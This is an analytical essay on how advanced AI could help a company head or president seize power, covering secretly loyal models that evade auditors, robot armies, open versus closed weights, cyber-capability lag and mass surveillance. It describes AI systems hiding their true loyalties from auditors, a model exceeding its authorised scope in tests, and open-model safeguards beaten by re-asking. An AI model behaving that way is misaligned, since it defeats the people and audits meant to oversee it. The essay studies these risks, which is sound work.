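Suppose that the chief executive of the leading AI company wants to seize power. She first replaces the company's researchers with AI systems that obey her. This removes the colleagues who might notice an odd training run, refuse to work on it or call a journalist. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that if a company told its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the instruction would backfire. In late 2026 she would still have needed human researchers, because people set research priorities at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

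She then orders the AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to her, and each generation trains the next to have the same loyalty. Only auditors could now discover it, and they may fail if their own AI is much weaker or if the company withholds its training data. But she can't be sure they will fail, because someone might keep a copy of the weights and examine it five years later with a better test. She also couldn't rely on current models to carry out her plan. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

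Next, the armed forces buy drones and robots that the company's AI has designed. Arms manufacturers have long sold weapons without being able to overthrow their customers, because several firms supply an army and its soldiers have loyalties of their own. A single AI company whose models designed and operated most of the weapons would face neither obstacle, though it would still have to get past the army's engineers and security staff, who already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson doubts that the plot would be easy even for very advanced AI, because a modern army would use hundreds of different systems in complicated combinations and the plotter would need hidden control over enough of them.

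A leader with exclusive control of military robots could order them to seize power without relying on soldiers who might refuse. Davidson thinks 10% of the robots could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, just as a few battalions have been enough when the rest of an army stood aside. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

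They also describe a company that never needs to deceive the army. It earns trillions of dollars, builds factories staffed by robots, and switches them to making small armed drones when the government tries to break it up. This plan avoids military inspectors, but the factories would be hard to hide. The government would have to act before they became dangerous, and a complex antitrust case can take years.

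Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised another problem for the executive with Davidson. If her AI can hide its true loyalty from auditors, it may also be hiding a different loyalty from her. Someone with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of handing the world to a machine with its own aims. Davidson replied that she could have much better tests than the auditors, so an AI that had learned to pass theirs would not necessarily pass hers. But he conceded that a company worried about this would hesitate to rush its systems into the army, as the plot requires. The risk would therefore deter cautious executives most, and they are probably not the main danger.

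### A coup by the head of government

A president can do much of this in the open. In a scenario Davidson described on the AXRP podcast, the United States rushes to deploy military AI because of tension with China. The president demands that the machines obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. Critics object that he could use them for a coup, but he gets his way because he has loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents.

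A personal robot army would replace soldiers who are loyal to the Constitution. Davidson believes that the Constitution's purpose clearly rules out such an army, but he is not confident that its wording does, since its framers did not foresee one. Existing practice does not settle the question either. According to Davidson and colleagues, military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping them within the law. If an army removes the operators and changes nothing else, nobody is left to judge whether an order is legal.

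In this scenario, the president also replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign in protest, but this time the work continues without them. In one version, he pressures the courts into permitting the change. AI probably could not have run a government in late 2026, since OpenAI's own research agents often needed help with tasks shorter than a working day. But a president who only wanted to monitor opponents or draft dismissal letters would need much less than full automation.

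He then starts to ignore Congress and court rulings. When crowds gather, he sends drones to clear the square, an order human soldiers might have refused. He will probably use no more force than he needs, because he still benefits from looking legitimate. Officials who resist lose their jobs and may go to prison. He doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist because, as Davidson observes, the strategy is obvious once the robots obey him.

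Having better AI than his opponents would help someone trying to seize power while he still needs to win arguments and elections. AI is more advanced at persuasion than at political strategy. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Davidson expects skill at political strategy to come later, because developers cannot easily tell during training whether a plan would have worked, while coding and mathematics give much quicker feedback.

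Leaders have defeated checks and balances without AI. Davidson cites Venezuela, a democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, and Hungary, where the government gradually removed checks on its power. There are far fewer examples involving companies, such as the American fruit company that helped arrange a coup in a poor country. A power grab by a government is therefore more plausible than one by a company, although the company would start with better access to AI.

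### How likely this is, and who could still stop it

Davidson told the AXRP podcast that he put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will develop superhuman AI and that their leaders will use it to increase their own influence. He is less sure that any of them would do something as egregious as instil a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He gave two uncertain steps roughly 40% each, which makes 16%, then wondered whether to go higher because a company and a president offer separate routes. The 10% rests on other judgements and is a reasonable sign of how seriously he takes the danger, but the frequency of past coups does not support it, because coups have been very rare in established democracies.

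One objection is that a usurper would still have to overcome rival firms, courts, armies and voters. Rival firms are a serious obstacle to a company executive trying to seize power. If two companies have similar models, each can check the other's model for secret loyalties, and the army can buy from both. Davidson suggests that one company's system could operate a robot while another's could shut it down. Rivalry helps less against a president, who may be able to pressure all the companies at once.

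Courts are slow compared with a company that might make years of technological progress in a few months, and American law permits a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively. But a court could rule on who may command autonomous weapons before the army deploys many of them, while human soldiers would still uphold the decision. Voters can likewise remove a president who demands a personal robot army, but only before he has one, because afterwards he can refuse to leave. In many countries, voters or their representatives would also have to resist a leader's argument that a foreign enemy leaves no time for safeguards.

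All of these checks still work, and together they probably make a coup in an established democracy very hard with the AI of late 2026. Davidson argues that they depend on people whom AI may replace, and that nobody may notice the loss until the checks are needed. The argument is most convincing when automation happens piecemeal, with a good reason for each step, and least convincing when it requires one person to keep a large technical project secret for years.

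### Whether public weights would have stopped them

In the company scenario, public weights would be most useful at the audit. Outsiders with a model as capable as the executive's could use it to search her products for secret loyalties and understand what she was doing. A rival company with an equally capable closed model could do much the same, so competition at the frontier would provide a large part of this protection without open release. Publishing the weights would also let auditors, journalists and opposition parties investigate without anyone's permission, and two companies could not remove this protection by colluding.

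Publishing her own model's weights would let outsiders examine them, but she could publish a clean version and sell the army one with a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues also think that auditors may need the training data and code to find such a loyalty. Developers of open-weight models usually keep both private.

The public model is more likely to be several months behind hers, given the gap that Bengio and colleagues estimated. While people still do most of the AI research, opponents with such a model might be able to understand her plans and organise against them. But if Davidson's estimate of three years' progress in four months is right, the same delay could leave them with a model too weak to audit hers, as GPT-2 would be for auditing ChatGPT. Open models that trail the frontier therefore protect much better against a slow accumulation of power than against a sudden one.

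Even if everyone had the same model weights, an executive with more hardware would still have an advantage. Davidson and colleagues note that the score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80% when it used more computation to answer. An opposition party running the executive's model on a rented server would face an executive running millions of copies.

Public weights would help even less against the president. His opponents could use them to draft lawsuits, expose propaganda and plan protests, which might matter a lot before he controlled the army. But they could not install their own AI on his robots, and their AI would have no legal authority to act in place of his officials. Davidson gave this answer when Filan asked why other people would not use AI to resist.

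Publishing a frontier model's weights might even help a president who wants a version loyal to him. If the model is closed, he needs the developer to supply that version, and the developer can refuse or insist on safeguards. His own staff could download and retrain an open-weight model without the developer's help. Publication would therefore remove one party that could refuse him, though it would also make it easier for others to oppose him.

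Davidson and colleagues write that making every capability public would do the most to reduce exclusive access, but that some capabilities are too dangerous for this. They would generally share strategic and persuasive capabilities with the public. If a developer withholds these, they want independent people, such as journalists and legislators from several parties, to have the same access as the company's executives. They would give cyber capabilities first to those who defend critical systems, give employees and auditors access to AI research capabilities, and have several government bodies oversee military capabilities. A developer could do all of this through a hosted service, so their argument against exclusive control is not by itself an argument for publishing weights.

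Davidson discussed open source on the AXRP podcast while comparing coups with biological attacks by terrorists. He thought preventing open release might become necessary at some point, or might never be. In his view, that depended partly on how far closed models stay ahead and how quickly society can use them to build defences.

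## Who gains most when a capable model is released

Davidson and colleagues value wider access mainly as protection against the people who already have the most capable AI. But a published model also reaches governments, armies and rich firms that did not have it before, and they own far more hardware than a newspaper or an opposition party.

### Equal weights and unequal hardware

A rough measure of what an organisation can do with AI is its AI labour, the number of copies it runs multiplied by the quality of each copy's work. If one processor runs one copy, and a copy of the newest model has a quality of 1, a developer with 1,000,000 processors has 1,000,000 units of AI labour. A newspaper with 1,000 processors has none if the developer keeps the weights private and refuses to sell access. If the developer publishes the weights, the newspaper has 1,000 units, a thousandth of the developer's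 total. A real frontier model needs several processors per copy, which lowers both totals but leaves the ratio the same.

The newspaper clearly gains from the release. Whether power in society becomes more equal depends on who else lacked such a model and can now use this one. The table also includes a government with as many processors as the developer but no model of its own.

| Actor | Processors | AI labour without release | AI labour after release |
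|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Government without a model | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Newspaper | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The developer gains nothing from the release. The government gains a thousand times as much as the newspaper, which may be investigating it.

In practice the newspaper and the government can both already run older open models, so neither starts from zero. If the best of these models has a quality of 0.5, the new release doubles the AI labour of both, taking the newspaper from 500 units to 1,000 and the government from 500,000 to 1,000,000. Both gain on the developer, but the government still has 1,000 times as much AI labour as the newspaper.

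Developers often keep a better model than the one they publish. If each copy of the private model does twice as much work, the developer's lead over the newspaper grows to 2,000 to 1. This factor depends on how far the public model lags and how fast models improve. If quality doubles every four months, a four-month lag doubles the lead and an eight-month lag quadruples it. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, a four-month lag would multiply the lead by 16, to 16,000 to 1.

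This arithmetic treats many poor copies as equal to fewer good ones, which is sometimes wrong. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, and a thousand copies might do no better than one. The best models reached that outcome for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

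Running more copies of a model can help with a task it completes only sometimes. Kimi K3 finished a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, someone who can afford 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success.

Extra AI labour does not always bring more power. A newspaper may need only 1,000 copies of a model to search a leaked archive, and a government gains little by searching the same archive a thousand times. The government's advantage in hardware matters more for work that grows with the population, such as reading everybody's messages.

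Some evidence suggests that users of open models have very unequal hardware. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face, analysed weekly downloads from that site, the main one for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) to about 20 billion, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. They conclude that a few users can run enormous models while the typical developer cannot. But small models are good enough for jobs such as sorting text, so the low median may partly reflect what people need.

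### How far open models lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a data insight of May 29, 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the lag did not obviously shrink. The lag also varies by task, and on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly it was about seven months.

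Hacking ability matters for the balance of power. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks. They ranged from work for a technical person with little security knowledge to work for an expert with more than ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

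AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also warns that open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The later test of Kimi K3 supports this warning. That model beat GLM-5.2, but on average it reached only step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

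Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier, because the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open model.

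These estimates probably understate the lag between a developer's own staff and the public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* also found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Applying that factor to Epoch's average would give a lag of nearly eight months. But the post also notes that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

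Open models partly make up for lower quality by being cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times, although it did not get as far in the attack. Low prices help a small organisation afford more copies, but a rich one can buy more too.

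### Who supplies open models and who earns from them

The sources of open models have changed considerably. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads, American developers 15.8%, unaffiliated individuals 33.8%, and international or online groups 23.8%. The researchers counted at most one download per user per day. In many comparisons they included only models less than a year old, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses.

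This suggests a wide distribution of power, but many individuals and online groups publish adapted versions of other developers' models. Three groups that repackage models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, and one of the ten most downloaded models was a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen. The 17.1% therefore very probably understates how much people depend on Chinese developers. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the past year, but that figure covers a later period and may assign credit differently. Longpre and colleagues also found that concentration fell for several years but rose again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads.

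The dependence is greatest for the most capable open models. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the analyst firm RedMonk found in September 2026 that nearly all the largest and best ones were Chinese. China's government supports their developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, so the supply of new models depends partly on Beijing. Some Chinese developers have already tightened their terms. Moonshot put stricter conditions on Kimi K3 than on its predecessor, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen model. Amazon's open model Ergo is an American alternative, but Raschka put it 177 days behind the leading closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

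Download counts are a poor measure of power because a ministry that downloads a model once and runs 100,000 copies counts as much as a student who tries it for an afternoon. Usage figures reflect power more closely, but they are less reliable.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported in 2026 that open models had roughly a third of real-world AI usage and 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla research but gives 20% of usage, measured by the amount of text that models process. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, lists Mozilla's sources as a survey of 1,494 developers and data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Longpre and colleagues had decided against using OpenRouter because it has a limited group of users and favours models that people cannot easily get elsewhere. They also cite earlier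 work that gave closed models 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, which fits the 20% figure for open models better than the one-third figure.

Open models' low revenue share is partly good for customers, who save money by using them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models 70–90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. But developers also use revenue to buy processors. If closed developers collect nearly all the revenue, they can keep adding copies of their models, while open developers depend on outside funding.

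To see whether investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, Björkegren examined long-term US government bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 after each of 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. The pattern did not depend noticeably on how good the model was or, among open releases, on whether its developer was Chinese. Investors may expect the gains from open models to go to different people, or expect more firms to borrow to build on them. The release dates may also have coincided with other news. The study is weak evidence about who gains because these explanations cannot be told apart from bond yields alone.

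In September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, for about $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models and that nobody would need Nvidia chips to use it. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

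If Nvidia owned Hugging Face, it could make some models or rival chips less convenient to use, but it could not stop open models from spreading, because other sites can host the same files. Nvidia probably has more influence through its chips, since the number of processors a buyer has limits how many copies of a model it can run.

### When a provider can refuse a government

A government that rents a closed model depends on the company's continued consent. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, interprets this as a refusal to let private companies decide, through their usage policies, what AI the state may use for national security. Anthropic challenged the designation in court on March 9.

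Liberals have reason to distrust both sides in such a dispute. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and a company that can withhold a tool from an army has some power over defence policy. But a government that can shut out a supplier because of its usage policy discourages other suppliers from setting limits. The public then loses the kind of warning that Nixon's officials gave when they refused his order.

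Open weights let a government use a model without the supplier's consent. Grogan argues that "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms". He presents this as an advantage, and for many countries it is one. A small democracy that runs its health service on a downloaded model does not have to worry that a foreign company, or that company's government, will cut it off. But a government that wants to use AI against its own citizens has the same protection.

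A secret police force, for example, could run an open-weight model on its own servers to transcribe calls, translate messages and pick out critics, with far fewer staff who might refuse or leak. No provider could see the requests or cut off access. The model's safeguards might not do much to prevent this either. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests on recent open models, and that it could overcome DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The police would also have much more hardware than the people they watched.

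Armies could use open models in the same way, to analyse intelligence or help choose targets. They would also need sensors, weapons and secret data, which they usually already have.

The protection lost when a model is released depends on how well companies' refusals worked before. One company's refusal does little if a competitor will take the contract. Competition lets a government replace a provider that objects to its plans, just as it lets customers leave one that treats them badly. A government may also be able to force a company to cooperate. Much surveillance does not require a frontier model, and developers have already published models that can translate and sort messages. Keeping the next model closed would therefore prevent only those abuses for which existing open models do not work well.

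Refusals can hurt defenders too. When Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to @IT, it then used Zhipu's open-weight GLM for its defence. To a provider, a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out. Liberals who rely on providers to refuse the secret police therefore have to accept that providers will sometimes refuse victims of attacks as well.

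### Coups by people outside the laboratories

Conspirators without an AI company's laboratory or a president's army could still download an open-weight model. If it were good enough at hacking, they might need far fewer helpers.

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws with little human guidance. The company gave access to selected firms, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix their systems first. If developers eventually publish equally capable models, a handful of people could attempt attacks that once required many specialists, any of whom might have exposed the plan.

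They might wait for a disputed election, when officials and soldiers are already unsure whom to obey, and then attack banks, telephone networks and government systems at the same time. They could succeed without defeating the army if they stopped loyal units from communicating for a few hours, or disabled any autonomous weapons it had come to rely on.

Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, though. After the attack, someone has to give orders that soldiers and officials will follow, and a group of hackers has no troops and no claim to office. A faction of officers or politicians with some followers but few technical staff is a more plausible user of such a model. If the faction used a hosted service, the provider might notice the preparations and alert the authorities, but no provider could do this if the faction ran an open-weight model itself.

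The models of 2026 were probably too weak for this. The network that Kimi K3 broke into once in ten attempts had no active defenders, and its designers had built a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. That is a serious problem for those businesses, but military and government systems are usually harder targets.

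A government would normally have more copies of a better model than the plotters, but this might not be enough. Defenders have to fix every serious flaw because attackers may need only one, and this takes time. AISI presents the lag of four to seven months as a chance to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards, but Anthropic expected that securing the world's digital infrastructure might take years. If developers withheld open models until that work was finished, the companies with the best closed models would decide who got help with their defences in the meantime. A bank in Project Glasswing could repair its systems early, for example, while a small country's election office might have to wait.

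### Whether keeping weights private restrains strong states

Supporters of release can reply that strong states could train or steal capable models whatever developers decide, which extends Howard's argument about licensing. These states could also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If so, keeping weights private mainly withholds them from dissidents, small firms and poor countries.

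The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June 2026 that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies believe that governments can no longer restrict AI's offensive capabilities to well-meaning users. He agrees, because open models have advanced so quickly. This is a good argument that Anthropic cannot contain such capabilities alone. But attackers can get these capabilities partly because other developers publish their models' weights, so the argument does not show what would happen if all those developers stopped.

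China is the best example for the supporters' reply, since its companies build models close to the frontier, though they depend partly on others. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how the United States tightened its rules on renting out advanced chips in Asia, while American developers made their models harder to distill. Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it could not get enough chips. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they relied on distillation. Tom's Hardware suggests that these pressures could widen the Chinese lag from three to six months to about nine, but a state nine months behind the frontier would still have powerful models.

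The reply is less convincing for a rich autocracy that has cameras, obedient police and money for processors, but few AI researchers. It resembles the government in the earlier example, which gained 1,000,000 units of AI labour from a release that gave the newspaper 1,000. Closed weights might restrain such a government for years, unless it stole a model or bought a service from an American or Chinese company on terms it liked. Some strong states would therefore gain much more from a release than others.

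Better evidence could show which claim is right in which countries. The most direct evidence would be contracts, leaks or court cases that show which models police forces and armies use. Release has made a difference if they run downloaded models after providers refused to serve them, but withholding the weights would have changed little if they mostly use models from their own companies or willing foreign suppliers. The American dispute offers a smaller test. If another closed supplier promptly did what Anthropic's policies ruled out, a single company's refusal is a weak check whether or not open models exist.

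If the Chinese lag stays at a few months despite tighter controls on chips and distillation, strong states can probably keep up without anyone's permission. If it grows to a year or more, the restrictions are holding them back, although researchers would have to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing access to models. A confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state would also support the reply. Bengio and colleagues knew of none as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence against theft, since a successful thief would want to keep it secret.

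Researchers would also need to find out what weaker groups lose when frontier weights stay private. In one case, Hugging Face's defence against the cyberattack, a hosted service failed and an open model worked. But most small firms, newspapers and activists may manage with small or year-old models, given the low median size of downloaded models. If so, withholding the newest model weakens them very little. The claim that it does weaken them would be much stronger if many of them needed frontier abilities that no provider would sell them, and had the hardware to run such a model.

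## How misuse of open models could lead to central control

Open models can also help concentrate power even when nobody uses them to seize it. Suppose a criminal gang downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and uses it to shut down the hospitals of a large city. Frightened voters demand protection, and the government gains the power to monitor what people run on their computers. Ten years later, the monitoring continues even though the gang is in prison. Many supporters of open release distrust governments above all, but in this scenario a careless release would have led to the government powers they fear most.

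### The steps from release to emergency powers

The story has six links. Each depends on the one before it, and each can fail.

| Link | What must hold | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model spreads | It gives people abilities they could not easily get elsewhere | Closed models or ordinary tools already do as much |
| Users remove its safeguards | Removal is cheap and leaves the dangerous ability intact | The developer kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data |
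| Someone does serious harm | A person with the motive also has the skills, the materials and a weak target | Physical steps go wrong, or defences hold |
| The public demands protection | People blame AI and expect a repeat | The cause stays unclear, or the harm reaches victims one at a time |
| The state takes broad powers | Narrower measures look too weak or too slow | Officials can protect the targets instead |
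| The powers outlast the danger | Nobody can force their repeal | Courts, journalists, voters or an expiry date |

If each link had a 50% chance of holding once the previous one had held, the whole chain would complete less than 2% of the time. If society faced those odds afresh every year, the chance of the chain completing at least once in 20 years would be about 27%. These odds are invented and only illustrate why doubt about one link is not enough to dismiss the risk.

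The fourth link depends heavily on the kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented. These crimes harm victims individually, and they have mostly led to calls for better policing and new offences. An attack that closed every hospital in a city on the same morning would probably produce a very different political response, even if scams did more damage over a year.

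### Why cheap AI could outrun open societies

Samuel Hammond's 2023 essays explain why he expected liberal governments to cope badly with AI. The first, *AI and Leviathan*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, begins with a thought experiment in which cheap glasses let anyone see through walls and clothes. Houses no longer give privacy, even though nobody has broken into them. People could accept nudity, line their homes and underwear with lead, or support a state that inspects everyone's glasses. An agreement not to use the glasses would collapse because each person gains by breaking it.

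Hammond considers AI very close to this already. It can locate people in a room from disturbances in a WiFi signal, for example, and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. He doesn't want to pause AI development, and he regards open models as an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few large companies. But he writes that if abilities useful for attack spread before society adapts, "open source maximalism could even jeopardize the cause of freedom itself".

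Hammond expects dangerous misuse to be rare, but thinks a few people can change the rules for everyone. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared places ban peanuts. Airport security also grew after a handful of terrorists attacked. If AI made similar attacks possible in parks, shops and schools, more of these places might adopt airport-style security.

In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond argues that liberal governments will also adopt AI more slowly than private firms, partly because their own laws restrain them. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly from a person's face, the American Constitution would still protect defendants from having to incriminate themselves. American law also forbids employers to demand lie-detector tests, but it could not easily stop them from secretly recording job applicants. Monitoring would therefore move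 into private hands, and the state would weaken relative to the rest of society. Governments that noticed this would be tempted to clamp down.

The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes what might happen by the 2040s if the American government barely changed. Lawsuits written by AI overwhelm the courts, tax inspectors cannot track what people earn, and residents who can afford it buy their own drones and cameras. Private companies take over much of the work of inspectors, judges and police. Hammond cites a small precedent in New York, where taxis fell from about 90% of rides to about 10% within five years after ride-sharing apps arrived.

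Some countries then become police states or monarchies with intrusive surveillance, and others become failed states. The rest remain open societies because their governments have adopted AI well, following the model of Estonia's digital administration. Hammond expects America to be a failed state apart from scattered private cities and local jurisdictions, which scan vehicles at their borders and test sewage for engineered germs.

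Private order of this kind appeals to liberals because people can leave a community whose rules they dislike. But that freedom is of little use to someone whom no safe community will admit, or who finds the same rules everywhere. Hammond points out that a private city also owes its residents fewer rights than a government does. Its unelected owner could hold as much power over them as a mayor and police chief combined.

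Hammond offers these forecasts as informed speculation, and one already looks doubtful. He expected open models to fall further behind closed ones by about 2030, partly because legal risk would drive the most ambitious open projects underground. In 2026 they were only months behind, which strengthens his concern about how fast AI spreads. His main historical parallel, which links the English Civil War to the spread of printing, is weaker. The press was about two centuries old by then, and he concedes that the war had many causes. Still, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) keep the basic argument in *AGI, governments, and free societies*. They expect very capable AI to push societies either towards a despotic state, through surveillance, or towards an absent one, as private groups with AI make governments seem less legitimate.

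### When surveillance might be necessary

Hammond thinks Americans overreacted to terrorism. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers a case in which extreme fear would be justified. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

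Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. It needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if common household materials had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, since other physicists would have made the same discovery. After several cities were destroyed, governments would have confiscated materials, raided homes and paid informers. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because the alternative is civil war with nuclear weapons.

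His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, that no institution can reliably solve global problems, and that people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty.

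To stop everyone who might misuse an open model, a state would have to watch everybody. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It might have to exist before the danger appeared, because a government might have only hours or days to respond to a discovery that anyone could copy. He suggests that a government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism".

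Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its dangers. He argues that a system designed calmly might be less dangerous than one improvised in a crisis. A liberal can accept that reasoning and still doubt that the system would stay switched off. The argument also applies imperfectly to model weights. Anyone who learns a simple recipe can repeat it at almost no cost, whereas few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Keeping weights private might therefore gain more time than Szilard could have gained by keeping quiet.

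The Intelligence Curse (2025) is a series of essays named after the fear that rulers will neglect people whose work they no longer need. It argues that people who value freedom should work hardest to prevent an AI catastrophe, because one could persuade voters to accept central control. The essays favour defences that make misuse less harmful, so that AI can spread safely, over locking down the AI laboratories, which would itself put the technology in very few hands. They propose government programmes on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines quickly.

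Such defences include ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in ventilation systems, sewage testing for new diseases, and AI that rewrites old software to remove flaws. The essays also propose requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders and identify their customers. This surveillance would cover a few dangerous purchases rather than everyone's daily life.

The essays unfairly describe the Panopticon as Bostrom's proposal, but they are right about the weakness in any plan for temporary central power, which is that its holders may not give it up. They cite Stalin, who used the strengthened state for repression even though Marxist-Leninist theory promised that the dictatorship would wither away. Their main disagreement with Bostrom is over whether good defences exist. Clean air would help against many germs, including engineered ones, but no comparable measure would protect a city from a bomb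 that anyone could build. If AI makes attacks easier only where defences are available, a liberal society can avoid most of what Bostrom describes.

### Safeguards and the biology trial

The second link in the chain is probably the strongest. Users can remove the safeguards from open models, and with some recent models they hardly need to. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 complied when British and American government testers asked it to help exploit software flaws and carry out attacks.

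Developers can make removing a model's safeguards less useful by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, although it may also weaken useful abilities. OpenAI used some protective techniques on its open GPT-OSS models and reported that even versions retrained for misuse did not reach its threshold for high capability. Leaving out data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model can be useful to most people without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but one that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

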